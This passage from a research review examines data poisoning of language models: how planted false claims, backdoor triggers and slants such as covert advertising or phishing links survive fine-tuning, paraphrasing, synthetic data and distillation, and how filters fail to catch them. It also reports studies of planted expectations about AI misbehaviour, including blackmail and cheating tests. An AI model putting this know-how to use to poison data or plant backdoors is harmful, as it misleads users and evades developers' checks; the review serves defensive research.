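The wording of the documents made a large difference. When they also gave the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, agreement fell to 39.9%. When the researchers wrote new documents with the denial inside the sentence, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win", agreement was 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The claim with 7% agreement was that an invented man was a dentist. In open answers the model denied this, but it still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank, which shows that even a direct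 denial can link a little-known person to the thing denied.

The counting argument shows how fact-checks could do harm. Suppose a corpus has 80 statements that Texas is larger and 20 that California is. Someone adds 20 fact-checks, each of which quotes the false claim four times and states the truth once. If training treats every quotation as an assertion, the totals become

$$n_T = 80 + 20 = 100, \qquad n_F = 20 + 80 = 100$$

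and the probability of "California" rises from 20% to 50%. If each fact-check instead states the truth five times and never repeats the false claim in a sentence of its own, there are 180 true statements to 20 false ones, and the probability falls to 10%.

This is a worst case, and ordinary pretraining may be less vulnerable. Language models identify Harry Potter as fictional, although the books state everything as fact. Much other text on the web treats him as a character, and varied pretraining data may reward a model for learning which texts to take literally. The fine-tuning data lacked this variety. The researchers tried on a small scale to teach models what the warnings meant, with mixed or negative results, and there seems to be no test of negation neglect in a model pretrained from scratch.

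There is one hint that the effect occurs outside the laboratory. In rough early tests, the researchers found that some models repeated a retracted scientific paper's conclusions when asked about its topic, even though they knew about the retraction when asked about the paper itself. But the training data probably also included copies without the retraction notice, and the models may have learned the conclusions from those.

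In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on documents with warnings and on 150 questions about the claim, with answers that denied it or did not mention it. The model learned to predict the documents as well as before but denied the claim in conversation. When the researchers removed the questions and kept training on the documents, the belief soon returned. A belief may also return if a developer corrects it with chat examples in post-training and later trains the model on more web text that contains the claim.

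Deleting or rewriting a false page therefore seems safer for a developer than labelling it. Corrections should state the truth directly, as Tian and Rizoiu's text did when it corrected false capitals.

### Planted expectations that go through post-training

Tice and colleagues tested the effect of post-training, which most of this work leaves out. They added synthetic documents to the training data of base models to plant expectations about how AI systems behave, then put the models through fine-tuning and DPO. In one set of documents, an AI resists a temptation, such as a chance to make its successor loyal to its own values, and in the other set it gives in.

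Planting a belief about how AI systems behave differs from planting a fact about the world. Nobody can look up what an AI will do in a reference work, and a model that learns to expect bad behaviour from AI systems may behave badly itself because it has learned that it is an AI system. Post-training also deals constantly with an assistant's conduct, which isn't true of geography.

The documents made up about 1% of the training text, ten times the highest dose in Graf and colleagues' brand experiment. This came to 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. Midtraining was a final stretch of 50 billion tokens with more high-quality data. The test had 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad option. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents per question in each set, showing AIs in similar scenarios, so the documents closely matched the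 main test. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

Post-training consisted of two passes over 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on roughly 260,000 preference pairs. The safety examples in this data mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test was about deception, power-seeking and similar risks.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents appeared. Some models got them throughout training, others only in midtraining, and a third group in an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic, after midtraining. The table gives the share of bad choices on the main questions. The prompts told both base and post-trained models that they were an AI. The last column gives retention, calculated from each model's difference from the model without synthetic documents.

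| Behaviour in the documents | When added | Base model | After post-training | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic documents | – | 44.7% | 41.0% | – |
| Good | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% |
| Good | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% |
| Good | After midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% |
| Bad | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | reversed |
| Bad | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 26% |
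| Bad | After midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% | 23% |

The good expectations lasted much better than the bad ones. Post-training pushes a model towards good conduct, so it may have reinforced the good expectations and weakened the bad ones. It would neither reinforce nor weaken a false fact that it doesn't cover.

Retention depends on the system prompt. Without one, the good documents kept between 28% and 61% of their effect, and the late bad documents kept about 40%. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good documents throughout still made 25 percentage points fewer bad choices than the clean model. Each kind of model comes from a single training run, and the error margins of roughly one to three points reflect only differences between prompt formats. The surviving shifts of about 6 points from the late bad documents are therefore less certain than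 the much larger shifts from the good documents.

The strangest result is that the model with bad examples throughout pretraining was worse than the clean model before post-training but clearly better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. But the rate of bad choices had already dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, when the proportion of bad examples was still the same, and they have no clear explanation for that. If this reversal is real, measuring a base model won't always show even the direction of the effect that users will see.

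The good documents cut base models' bad choices on the textbook questions from 40% to 6%, even though no documents were written for those scenarios. The bad documents had no effect on these questions when they appeared throughout training, but raised the rate of bad choices to 60% or more when they came late. Post-training removed most of the documents' effects on personality tests.

Ordinary web text that nobody planted to influence a model can apparently create such expectations too. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, the base model's rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 31%. After post-training, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still almost 10 percentage points with the prompt used for the table, but only 4 without a system prompt.

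### Data order and content

An early objection was that the results might reflect the order of the data and not its content, and that the documents might work just as well in fine-tuning. The comparison of stages addresses part of this. The models trained on the documents only in midtraining and those trained on them afterwards got the same 500 million synthetic tokens, but the later placement had a larger effect on the base models in both directions. For the good documents, it also had a larger effect than 5.5 billion tokens spread over the whole of training. After post-training, however, the model with good documents throughout had the lowest rate of bad choices. So order matters, but the earliest data was not the most influential for its size. Tice and colleagues did not put the documents after post-training, which would have tested the objection fully.

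Poisoned web text may have much more effect in the last part of pretraining than the same amount spread evenly throughout, but developers use smaller and better-vetted sources in that part, which makes it harder for an attacker to get text into it.

Beliefs planted later in training may also be easier to remove. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test about animal welfare, while a model trained on question-answer pairs with similar content scored 40%. The first model lost this advantage after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instructions.

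That is far less post-training than the four million examples that Tice and colleagues' late implants survived. The implant was also much smaller, at about 5 million tokens compared with 500 million, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used LoRA while the other models were trained in full. The comparison with question-answer pairs is also uneven, because the model learned from only 0.19 million tokens of those. Together, the two experiments suggest that implanting a belief late doesn't by itself make it fragile, and that the implant's size or the training method may matter more.

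### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the approach in a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about badly behaved ones. The third skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because that training could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

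On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the good documents led to the best behaviour and the bad ones to the worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three versions behaved much better overall. The gap shrank further on the textbook questions. The post's introduction says that the harm from the bad documents tends to disappear after reasoning training, but its detailed results still show a clear difference on these questions.

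The effect did not carry over to more realistic tests. OpenAI ran seven evaluations with chat prompts, including tests of deception in real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with the company's rules and willingness to blackmail someone. The versions trained on good and bad documents did about equally well on five of them. The version trained on good documents behaved better on the blackmail test, but the version trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

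On every chat evaluation, both versions did at least as well as the one trained without any of the synthetic documents. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to the model, whichever choice the AI in the story makes. This resembles Tice and colleagues' odd result that bad examples throughout pretraining led to better behaviour in the end.

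In the agentic tests, the model worked on tasks in which it could secretly break rules, or on coding problems it could pass only by cheating. Results varied between tests, but the averages of the three versions did not differ significantly. Additional reinforcement learning changed the model's behaviour more than the documents did.

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Both found a lasting effect on questions that closely resembled the documents. Tice and colleagues could not run agentic tests because their models were not capable enough. Their only test that was far from the documents measured personality, and post-training removed most of the effect there. The OpenAI model was more capable and went through reinforcement learning, which the earlier models did not. But OpenAI tried only one dose, trained on the synthetic documents without mixing in other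 text, and inserted them at only one point. It presents the results as preliminary and shows the scores only in charts, so readers cannot calculate retention for each stage.

The failure to spread to distant tasks is less reassuring for planted facts than for planted conduct. An attacker who wants a model to say that California is larger than Texas only needs to change its answers to questions about the two states, which are very close to the planted text. Some of the effect on such questions remained even after reasoning training. A more direct test would implant a false fact from *Believe It or Not* in a base model of similar size, put the model through the same reasoning training, and then give it a task that depends on the fact, such as programming an oven. No one seems to have published such a test.

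## Transmission through synthetic data

The false claim about Texas can get from one model's training data into another's in two ways. The first is rewriting, where a developer has a model rephrase web pages to make better training text, and some of those pages already contain the claim. The rewriting model doesn't have to hold the belief, since it only has to restate each page's content. The second is generation, where a model that does hold the belief answers prompts and a developer trains the next model on the answers. The attacker's pages aren't used at that point, and the claim usually spreads only if a prompt leads the model to state it.

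### How developers use synthetic text

Developers use synthetic data at almost every stage of building a model. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. Companies rarely publish how much they use at each stage, but open datasets give an idea of the scale. FinePhrase, described in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), contains 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text, almost five times as much text as Zhang and colleagues used to pretrain their poisoned models.

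Rewriting training text may improve a model's overall accuracy. *Recycling the Web* (2025) compared models trained on the top 10% of raw web text with models that also trained on the top 10% of rewritten text. On the main multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.6% with the rewritten text and 23.4% without it. But the comparison did not involve planted claims, and a particular false claim could still survive rewriting even if the average score improves.

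Some methods are designed to preserve facts. *AFCS* (2026) selects facts from a source corpus, has a model write new text around them, and measures how many of the source facts the new text covers. One reason is that ordinary rewriting can omit details such as precise dates. But coverage measures only faithfulness to the source, so a method that scores well would presumably preserve a false claim such as "California is larger than Texas" as reliably as a true one.

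### What survives a paraphrase

Graf and colleagues put several kinds of poison into web pages that had passed their quality filters. They split each page into passages of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every passage in the style of Wikipedia. Then they counted how many of the rewritten pages still contained the poison.

| Planted content | Pages | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 300 | 65.3% |
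| Harmful answer from a backdoor attack | 300 | 70.0% |
| Trigger for that harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition | 310 | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing should preserve a planted belief more easily than a backdoor, because it keeps the meaning of a passage and changes the wording. The claim that Citroën is better than Renault can be worded in many ways. A backdoor trigger is often a short, meaningless string, such as a row of random characters, so a rewriter has no reason to keep it and no way to rephrase it. A backdoor also needs both the trigger and the response to survive, whereas one sentence is enough to carry a belief.

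The repetition test slightly exaggerates the contrast. It required at least 20 characters from before the trigger to reappear unchanged right after it, so even a faithful paraphrase would usually fail.

Rewriting removed the triggers from the harmful answers much more often than it removed the harmful content. It therefore mostly turned a backdoor into harmful text without a trigger, which may be less useful to an attacker but could still affect a model. A meaningful trigger might survive more often. Hu and colleagues' most effective backdoor responded to an ordinary kind of file path, and the poisoned documents explained the rule in prose. A paraphrase could preserve both the path and the explanation, although Graf and colleagues didn't test such a trigger.

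The 65.3% is 196 of 300 pages, with a margin of sampling error of about five points either way. Graf and colleagues do not break down the remaining third. GPT-4o-mini may have dropped the claims because they were off-topic, or softened them until the judge, GPT-4.1, no longer recognised them. These comparisons often contained no fact to check. GPT-4o-mini could presumably answer correctly about Texas, but correcting the page would have gone against its instructions to paraphrase.

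About half of the pages that kept the claim, or 34.3% of all pages, kept it as a question and answer. In the earlier training experiment, question-and-answer poison with labels still had a small effect on the largest models after fine-tuning, while poison without labels had none. Rewriting might therefore weaken a belief by removing the question-and-answer format in which users will ask about it.

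Rewriting could also help a planted belief take hold. Li, Cao and colleagues found that models learn faster from formal, correctly spelled text, and a Wikipedia-style paraphrase turns a sloppy comment into that kind of text. Rewriting also produces different wordings of the same comment, so a filter that looks for repeated passages is less likely to catch the copies. Graf and colleagues measured only the text and did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so the net effect on beliefs is unknown.

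### Whether rewriting dilutes the claim

Losing a third of the planted claims sounds like a partial defence. Whether it is one depends on how many true statements the rewriter loses as well. Let $s_F$ be the share of false statements that survive and $s_T$ the share of true ones. If a model matches the frequencies in its training text, as in the earlier counting argument, it gives the false answer a probability of

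$$p_F = \frac{s_F\,n_F}{s_F\,n_F + s_T\,n_T}$$

Suppose there are 80 statements that Texas is larger than California and 20 that California is larger. If 65.3% of each kind survive, about 52 true and 13 false statements remain, and the probability of "California" is still 20%. If the false statements survive at the same rate but 90% of the true ones do, the probability falls to about 15%. If only half of the true ones survive, it rises to about 25%.

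Graf and colleagues did not measure how many true statements survived. A planted comment under an unrelated article is probably less likely to survive than the article's own facts, because a paraphrase of a passage about gardening can easily leave out a remark about car brands. This difference would disappear if the attacker wrote whole pages about the claim, as the Pravda network does.

Losing poisoned pages matters much more for a backdoor than for a belief, because a backdoor has no opposing pages that are lost at the same time. At a survival rate of 1.2%, about 21,000 poisoned pages would have to go into the rewriter for 250 to come out. Paraphrasing therefore looks like a good defence against crude backdoors but a poor one against beliefs.

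### Rewriters that look for harm or error

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) fine-tuned four finished models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on poisoned data, with and without rewriting it first. Without a defence, five kinds of backdoor succeeded on an average of 74.6% of test prompts. When an 8-billion-parameter model paraphrased the training examples first, the average fell to 41.0%.

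The same paraphrasing did little against harmful examples without triggers. These made up 2% of 5,000 training examples and taught the models to comply with harmful requests generally. Averaged over the four models, compliance was about 69% without a defence and 62% after paraphrasing, and the two Llama models didn't improve.

Results were much better with a different rewriter, which looked up similar harmless examples for each training example and used them as a guide. Compliance after training fell to between 26% and 35%, and backdoor success fell to 30.7%. Instructing the rewriter to make the text safe, without the harmless examples, left average compliance at about 60%.

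In both this result and the page test, paraphrasing worked better against triggers than against plain content. But a false belief is harder to detect than harmful compliance. A rewriter can recognise a request for help with a crime from the text alone, whereas "California has the larger area" looks like any other sentence in an atlas. For factual claims, passages from a trusted reference work would take the place of the harmless examples. That could work for the size of Texas, but the only pages available about a little-known company might be the attacker's.

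A rewriter trained only for safety would probably leave a false fact unchanged. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for use during pretraining. The rewriter gets a passage and the text that follows, and is meant to replace that text if it is unsafe. If the text is safe, the rewriter is rewarded only for copying it exactly. By the end of training, its output overlapped with safe originals by about 98%. A wrong statement about the area of Texas is safe in this sense, so the rewriter would most likely copy it word for word.

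To improve factual accuracy, Tan and colleagues used a judge but no rewriter. A 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 16 continuations of a passage, a larger model scored each for factual errors and overall quality, and training favoured the best continuation over the worst. The average score on a set of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary further pretraining. The larger model also judged several of those tests, which may have inflated the gain. On the main multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which doesn't need a judge, the score rose from 22.4% to 27.7%.

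The judge compared each continuation with the original web text, which its instructions describe as "assumed accurate". The instructions also allow general knowledge as a source of truth, so the two sources conflict if the original text contains the planted claim. In that case, naming Texas as the larger state counts in a continuation's favour because it agrees with general knowledge, but also counts as a definite error because it contradicts the original text. Naming California agrees with the original text but contradicts general knowledge. The instructions don't specify which source takes precedence, so the outcome would depend on the judge.

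Tan and colleagues' method shows a difficulty for any filter that treats the source as the standard of truth, because a rewriter can accurately repeat a source's false claims. They planted no claims and designed the method to reduce invented facts, so this isn't a failure at its intended task.

It would be more promising to check claims against a source outside the corpus. Alber and colleagues checked their medical models' answers this way, and a developer could apply a similar check to training text before a model learns from it. The rewriter would also have to replace any false sentence. Adding a warning might achieve little, since models in experiments have learned false claims from documents that labelled them as false.

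### Answers from a model that holds the belief

Whether a planted belief appears in synthetic data depends as much on the prompts as on the belief. Liang and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They poisoned it during supervised fine-tuning, not pretraining, by planting content in 2% of about 5,000 examples, or about 100. They then had the model answer other prompts from the same collection and measured the infection rate, the share of answers that contained the planted content.

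The three kinds of poison tested were a hostile opinion of Donald Trump, the claim that the mathematical constant e is 3.14 (it is about 2.72), and the claim that OpenAI is the best technology company. The poison was written either as standalone statements or as answers to questions.

| Planted content | Infection rate, standalone statements | Infection rate, questions with answers |
|---|---|---|
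| Hostile opinion of Donald Trump | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| The constant e is 3.14 | 1.10% | 0.22% |
| OpenAI is the best technology company | 0.02% | 0.06% |

Infection rates for ordinary backdoors ranged from 0.00% to 0.45%, although the main text gives them as below 0.1%.

The low rates for OpenAI are weak evidence about transmission because the poisoned model had hardly learned the planted recommendation, giving it in at most 5.26% of direct tests. The false value of e is more informative. When the poison consisted of questions and answers, the model gave the wrong value in every direct test, yet only 0.22% of its synthetic answers contained it.

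Liang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely prompts touch on a planted topic. They searched three common training sets, with about 4.3 million prompts in total, and found that between 0.00% and 0.24% of the prompts in each set did so. A model that is wrong about a planted topic every time it is asked can therefore still produce an almost clean dataset.

The expected number of planted answers is then

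$$E = N \times q \times a$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts, $q$ is the share that touch the topic, and $a$ is how often the model gives the planted answer to those. Take $q$ = 0.09%, which Liang and colleagues found for one topic in a set of 939,343 prompts, and suppose the model always gives the planted answer. Then 5,000 prompts lead to

$$5{,}000 \times 0.0009 \times 1 = 4.5$$

or about 5 planted answers. All 939,343 prompts lead to about 845.

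A belief that has gone through post-training will usually be weaker than that. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, the highest dose left a shift of 2.6 percentage points after fine-tuning, measured by a test that compares two sentences. It is generous to assume that written answers would shift as much, but even then the 845 on-topic prompts would yield only about 22 more planted answers than a clean model would give.

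Liang and colleagues also conclude that poisoning the first model more heavily would never put more planted content into its synthetic data, because the attacker doesn't choose the prompts. The formula partly supports this, since $a$ can't exceed 1. But if at most 0.24% of prompts touch on a topic, on-topic answers can't account for their highest infection rate, 1.10%. Some answers must have contained the false value of e even though the researchers wouldn't have counted their prompts as being about e.

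That could happen in two ways. Many calculations use e even though the question doesn't mention it, so the search for on-topic prompts may have missed some. The model may also have brought up the claim where it didn't belong, as happened in some of the training runs for *Believe It or Not*. To include such cases, the formula needs another term:

$$E = N\,[\,q\,a + (1-q)\,b\,]$$

Here $b$ is how often the planted content appears in answers to off-topic prompts. Even a small $b$ matters because nearly all prompts are off-topic. With 939,343 prompts and $b$ = 0.1%, off-topic answers would contribute about 940 planted statements, more than the 845 from prompts on the topic. Liang and colleagues designed poison to appear in unrelated answers, which raised infection rates to tens of percent.

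A belief about the size of Texas probably behaves more like an opinion of a politician than like a belief about the value of e, because few tasks depend on it apart from direct questions about it. A developer could still raise $q$ by accident, for example by generating thousands of geography questions to improve a model's general knowledge.

### Small shares and large counts

An infection rate of 0.09% is less reassuring if the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data, as it does for the backdoor that needed about 250 documents regardless of corpus size. Applying that result here is an inference, because Liang and colleagues did not vary the number of prompts to test it.

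If a teacher answers 845 questions about the two states and names California in 60% of its answers, the next model trains on 507 false answers and 338 true ones. The infection rate is only 0.05%, but most of the answers on this topic are false. The other 938,498 answers, which cover recipes, code and other subjects, don't directly correct the claim.

The effect of these 507 answers would depend on what the next model has already learned. If its pretraining included thousands of correct statements about Texas, a few hundred false answers may not be enough. In *Believe It or Not*, implanting a false fact in a finished model typically took thousands of documents. Fine-tuning answers have the advantage of matching the format of a user's question, but they are much shorter than many of those documents. For an obscure claim that no true statements in the training data contradict, 507 answers could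 be plenty. With only 5,000 prompts, the teacher would give about three false answers, which would probably have little effect.

The counts can be larger for text written at pretraining scale. Assuming an average of 500 tokens per document, a collection of 486 billion tokens contains about 970 million documents. A topic that occurs in one document in a million would appear in about 970 of them.

Low infection rates also make the planted content hard to spot, because generated text contains many errors that no attacker put there. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) checked random samples of 10,000 documents and found factual errors in 1.81% of real documents, 15.09% of generated documents in a smaller run, and 8.65% of generated documents in a larger run. At the 8.65% rate, if 0.09% of documents were infected, roughly one in a hundred faulty documents would contain the planted claim.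 Someone who read a sample of errors would mostly see unplanted ones, such as wrong football transfers and company locations.

Going by Krestnikov's results, these ordinary errors probably do less damage to any single fact than a planted claim does, because they mostly differ from one another, whereas a teacher with a planted belief would repeat the same error. But a model can also have consistent misconceptions of its own, and these would spread in the same way as planted ones.

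Liang and colleagues also repeated the process over five generations, fine-tuning each model on the previous model's answers. With ordinary poison, the attack success rate fell sharply after the first model. The formula predicts this drop if each generation used a few thousand prompts, as their main experiments did, because each new model would train on only a handful of planted answers. Each later model would then give the planted answer less often, which lowers $a$ for the next round.

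Rewriting draws the false claims from the source pages every time, so it has no such built-in decline. If GPT-4o-mini's survival rate is typical, a developer who starts each new corpus from the same web crawl would reintroduce about two-thirds of the claims with every model. Rewriting already rewritten text would presumably lose more. If each pass kept 65.3% of the claims independently, about 43% would remain after two passes and 28% after three. Later passes may well lose a smaller share, because the surviving claims are already in the style the rewriter was asked to produce.

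## Transmission through distillation on a teacher's answers and probabilities

Distillation trains a student model to copy its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. Most prompts don't involve a planted claim. When one does, the student may receive the teacher's written answer, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, or a score for an answer the student wrote. How much the student can learn about the claim depends on which of these it receives.

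### The three losses

In sequence distillation, the teacher writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the student trains on it like any other fine-tuning example:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_T$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before the current token. The student learns only from the words the teacher wrote. If the answer gives California as the larger state, it doesn't show whether the teacher's probability for California was close to 1 or close to one half.

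Logit distillation usually starts from the same written answer but compares the two models' probabilities for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, at every position:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student therefore also learns the teacher's level of confidence.

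In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token of it. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, in which the two models trade places:

$$L_{\text{on}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad y \sim p_S$$

The student's own probabilities now weight the sum, so an answer that the student is very unlikely to give has little influence, however high the probability the teacher assigns it. The developer also has no teacher-written answers to read, because the teacher supplies only probabilities.

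All three losses are lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, provided the teacher samples its written answers at random. With unlimited training, the three methods would therefore give the student the same belief. In practice training is short, and the methods differ in how quickly and reliably they do so.

### A teacher that is wrong 70% of the time

Suppose an answer is about to name the larger state, and the teacher gives "California" a 70% probability and "Texas" 30%. The student initially gives "California" 10%.

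A single sampled answer has a 70% chance of naming California and a 30% chance of naming Texas. The student then trains towards a probability for "California" of 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. A developer who read only that answer would see nothing wrong.

Sampling more answers gives a closer estimate of the teacher's belief. The share that name California will typically be off by about 14 percentage points with 10 answers, 5 points with 100 and 1.4 points with 1,000. The full probabilities give the teacher's exact 70% for California from a single prompt. One training step won't bring the student to 70%, but every step uses that figure as the target.

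This assumes that the teacher samples at random. Many developers instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The teacher then names California in every answer, and the student trains towards 100% instead of 70%. If the teacher had favoured Texas by 60% to 35%, every answer would name Texas and the planted claim would disappear from the text. Greedy sequence distillation therefore strengthens the teacher's most probable answer and removes the others. A belief that post-training has reduced to a few percentage points would usually be removed, whereas logit distillation would still pass it on.

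Filtering the teacher's answers also works differently for text and probabilities. If the developer deletes every answer that names California, a student trained on the remaining text learns only "Texas". A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same text still gets a 70% target for "California" at the position where "Texas" appears. *Beyond Owls* (2026) handles this in its experiments by deleting unwanted tokens from the stored probabilities and rescaling the rest. That would leave "Texas" with 100% here, but the developer would need to know which word to delete.

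For on-policy distillation, the student's starting point matters much more. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, give approximate formulas for a choice between two answers. If $p$ is the student's probability for the false answer, $q$ the teacher's and $\eta$ the learning rate, the student's log-odds for the false answer change at these rates:

$$\text{forward KL: } 2\eta\,(q-p) \qquad\quad \text{reverse KL: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

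With $q$ at 70%, the rates (in units of $2\eta$) are as follows.

| Student's probability for "California" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.36 |

A student that is almost certain about Texas learns the false answer about 90 times more slowly under reverse KL, but one with real doubts learns it nearly as fast. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the formulas predicted the direction of change and the end point but not the speed, so the table is only a rough guide.

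A developer who judges the student by its similarity to the teacher would count 70% for "California" as a success. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) finds that a student can keep getting closer to a flawed teacher without getting closer to the truth. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) argues that distillation can itself distort a student's uncertainty, so a real student may not end up at 70%.

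### Slanted answers that grew stronger in the student

The closest evidence on slanted content comes from Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. They planted a slant in a teacher, distilled students from it and compared how often each model showed the slant. The main slant was advertising for an invented company called Gibble. For example, a poisoned model asked to summarise a complaint about broken glass would summarise it accurately and then recommend Gibble Shopping.

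The attacker in this experiment is a contractor who writes some of the examples for fine-tuning the teacher. The teacher, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 examples covering 20 tasks. It then answered 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks, and a 2-billion-parameter student trained on those answers. The poison made up 0.25% or 0.5% of the teacher's fine-tuning examples, so these rates aren't comparable to the pretraining poison rates in earlier experiments.

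In the first version of the attack, the teacher's training data included 25 advertisements, all in summaries of product reviews. After training, the teacher advertised in 69.4% of such summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither advertised on other tasks, and clean models never advertised. The student's prompts included 500 product reviews, so if the teacher advertised at the same rate when summarizing these, the student's training data contained about 350 advertisements, compared with 25 in the teacher's.

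The second version spread 50 advertisements over all ten of the student's tasks. On those tasks the rate was 69.2% in the teacher and 73.6% in the student. On tasks that neither model had trained on, it rose from 5.6% in the teacher to 33.4% in the student.

That sixfold increase may come from differences in the training data. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained advertisements, and its thousands of clean examples may have taught it where advertisements didn't belong. Roughly 3,500 of the student's 5,000 examples contained them, across every task it trained on, so little in its data tied them to a specific task. In the first version, nine of the student's ten tasks were clean, and the advertising didn't spread. A teacher that holds one planted belief about geography is more like that version.

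The paper also reports that on unseen tasks, the slant appeared up to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher, with one teacher advertising 1.6% of the time and its student 46.8%. The increase was much smaller on the tasks the attacker targeted. The table gives the results for attacks on a single task, including pairs of models from different families.

| Teacher and student | Slant | Teacher | Student |
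|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B | Advertising | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2 14B, Qwen2 7B | Advertising | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2 14B, Gemma 2 2B | Advertising | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B | Advertising | 55.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B | Phishing link | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B | Children's poems set in the United States | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B | Meat dishes suggested in recipe summaries | 46.8% | 72.4% |

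The student showed the slant more often in every row, and in two further tests with insecure code. The first increase, 7.5 points, is no larger than the variation between the three training runs, but nine increases out of nine are unlikely to be due to chance. Changing the model family made no obvious difference, as one would expect when the slant is visible in the teacher's answers, since any model can learn from text.

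The poems and recipes are the closest examples here to a planted belief, because they involve a theme rather than a fixed phrase. Chaudhari and colleagues used them in place of political narratives, which their organisations did not allow them to test. A language model judged whether each answer showed the theme.

Greedy decoding may account for part of the increase. Suppose a teacher advertises in 57% of its summaries and the student can't tell which reviews lead to an advertisement. The student would then give an advertisement a 57% probability for every review. Greedy decoding always picks the likelier option, so the student would advertise every time. In one test, the student exceeded the teacher by 10 to 12 points with decoding that searched for the most probable text, and by 5 to 8 points with random sampling. With 500 test prompts, chance could also explain much of that difference.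 *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation passes on a disproportionate amount of the teacher's incorrect behaviour, and passes on more of it as training relies more on the teacher.

In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment, using the teacher's probabilities made little difference to how often the student advertised. With logit distillation, the share of answers containing the advertisement rose by 4.2 points for the attack on a single task. For the attack on all ten tasks, it rose from 70.4% to 72.2% on those tasks but fell from 36.6% to 32.8% on unseen ones. The probabilities added little because most of the teacher's answers already contained the advertisement. The student's starting point mattered more. On unseen tasks, students that began as base models advertised in 50.6% of their answers, compared with 36.6% for those that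 had already been post-trained.

These results show that a strong, visible slant passes easily to a student, but a belief planted in pretraining would probably be much weaker by the time of distillation. The attacker's examples were in the teacher's final training data, so no later clean training weakened their effect. The advertising also didn't contradict anything the student had learned, because Gibble doesn't exist. A student that had already learned about Texas might be harder to influence, although such knowledge did little to protect Churina and colleagues' models.

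Chaudhari and colleagues also tested whether filters could catch the planted examples before the teacher trained on them. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, averaged 7.8 for the planted answers and 14.1 for clean ones, so a filter for surprising text would have removed clean answers instead of planted ones. Detectors of toxic or hurtful language did not help identify the planted answers. A 32-billion-parameter model that rated answers for bias from 1 to 10 gave planted and clean answers similar scores.

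The paper recommends separate rules for each task, such as forbidding review summaries from suggesting other shops. The student's developer could apply the same rules to the teacher's answers, which would catch the advertisements but not a false figure for the area of Texas.

### False facts and other model families

No published study seems to have implanted a false fact in a teacher and then distilled that teacher into a student from another model family. The advertising results suggest that the student would learn the false fact if enough prompts were about it, but those results involve a different kind of content.

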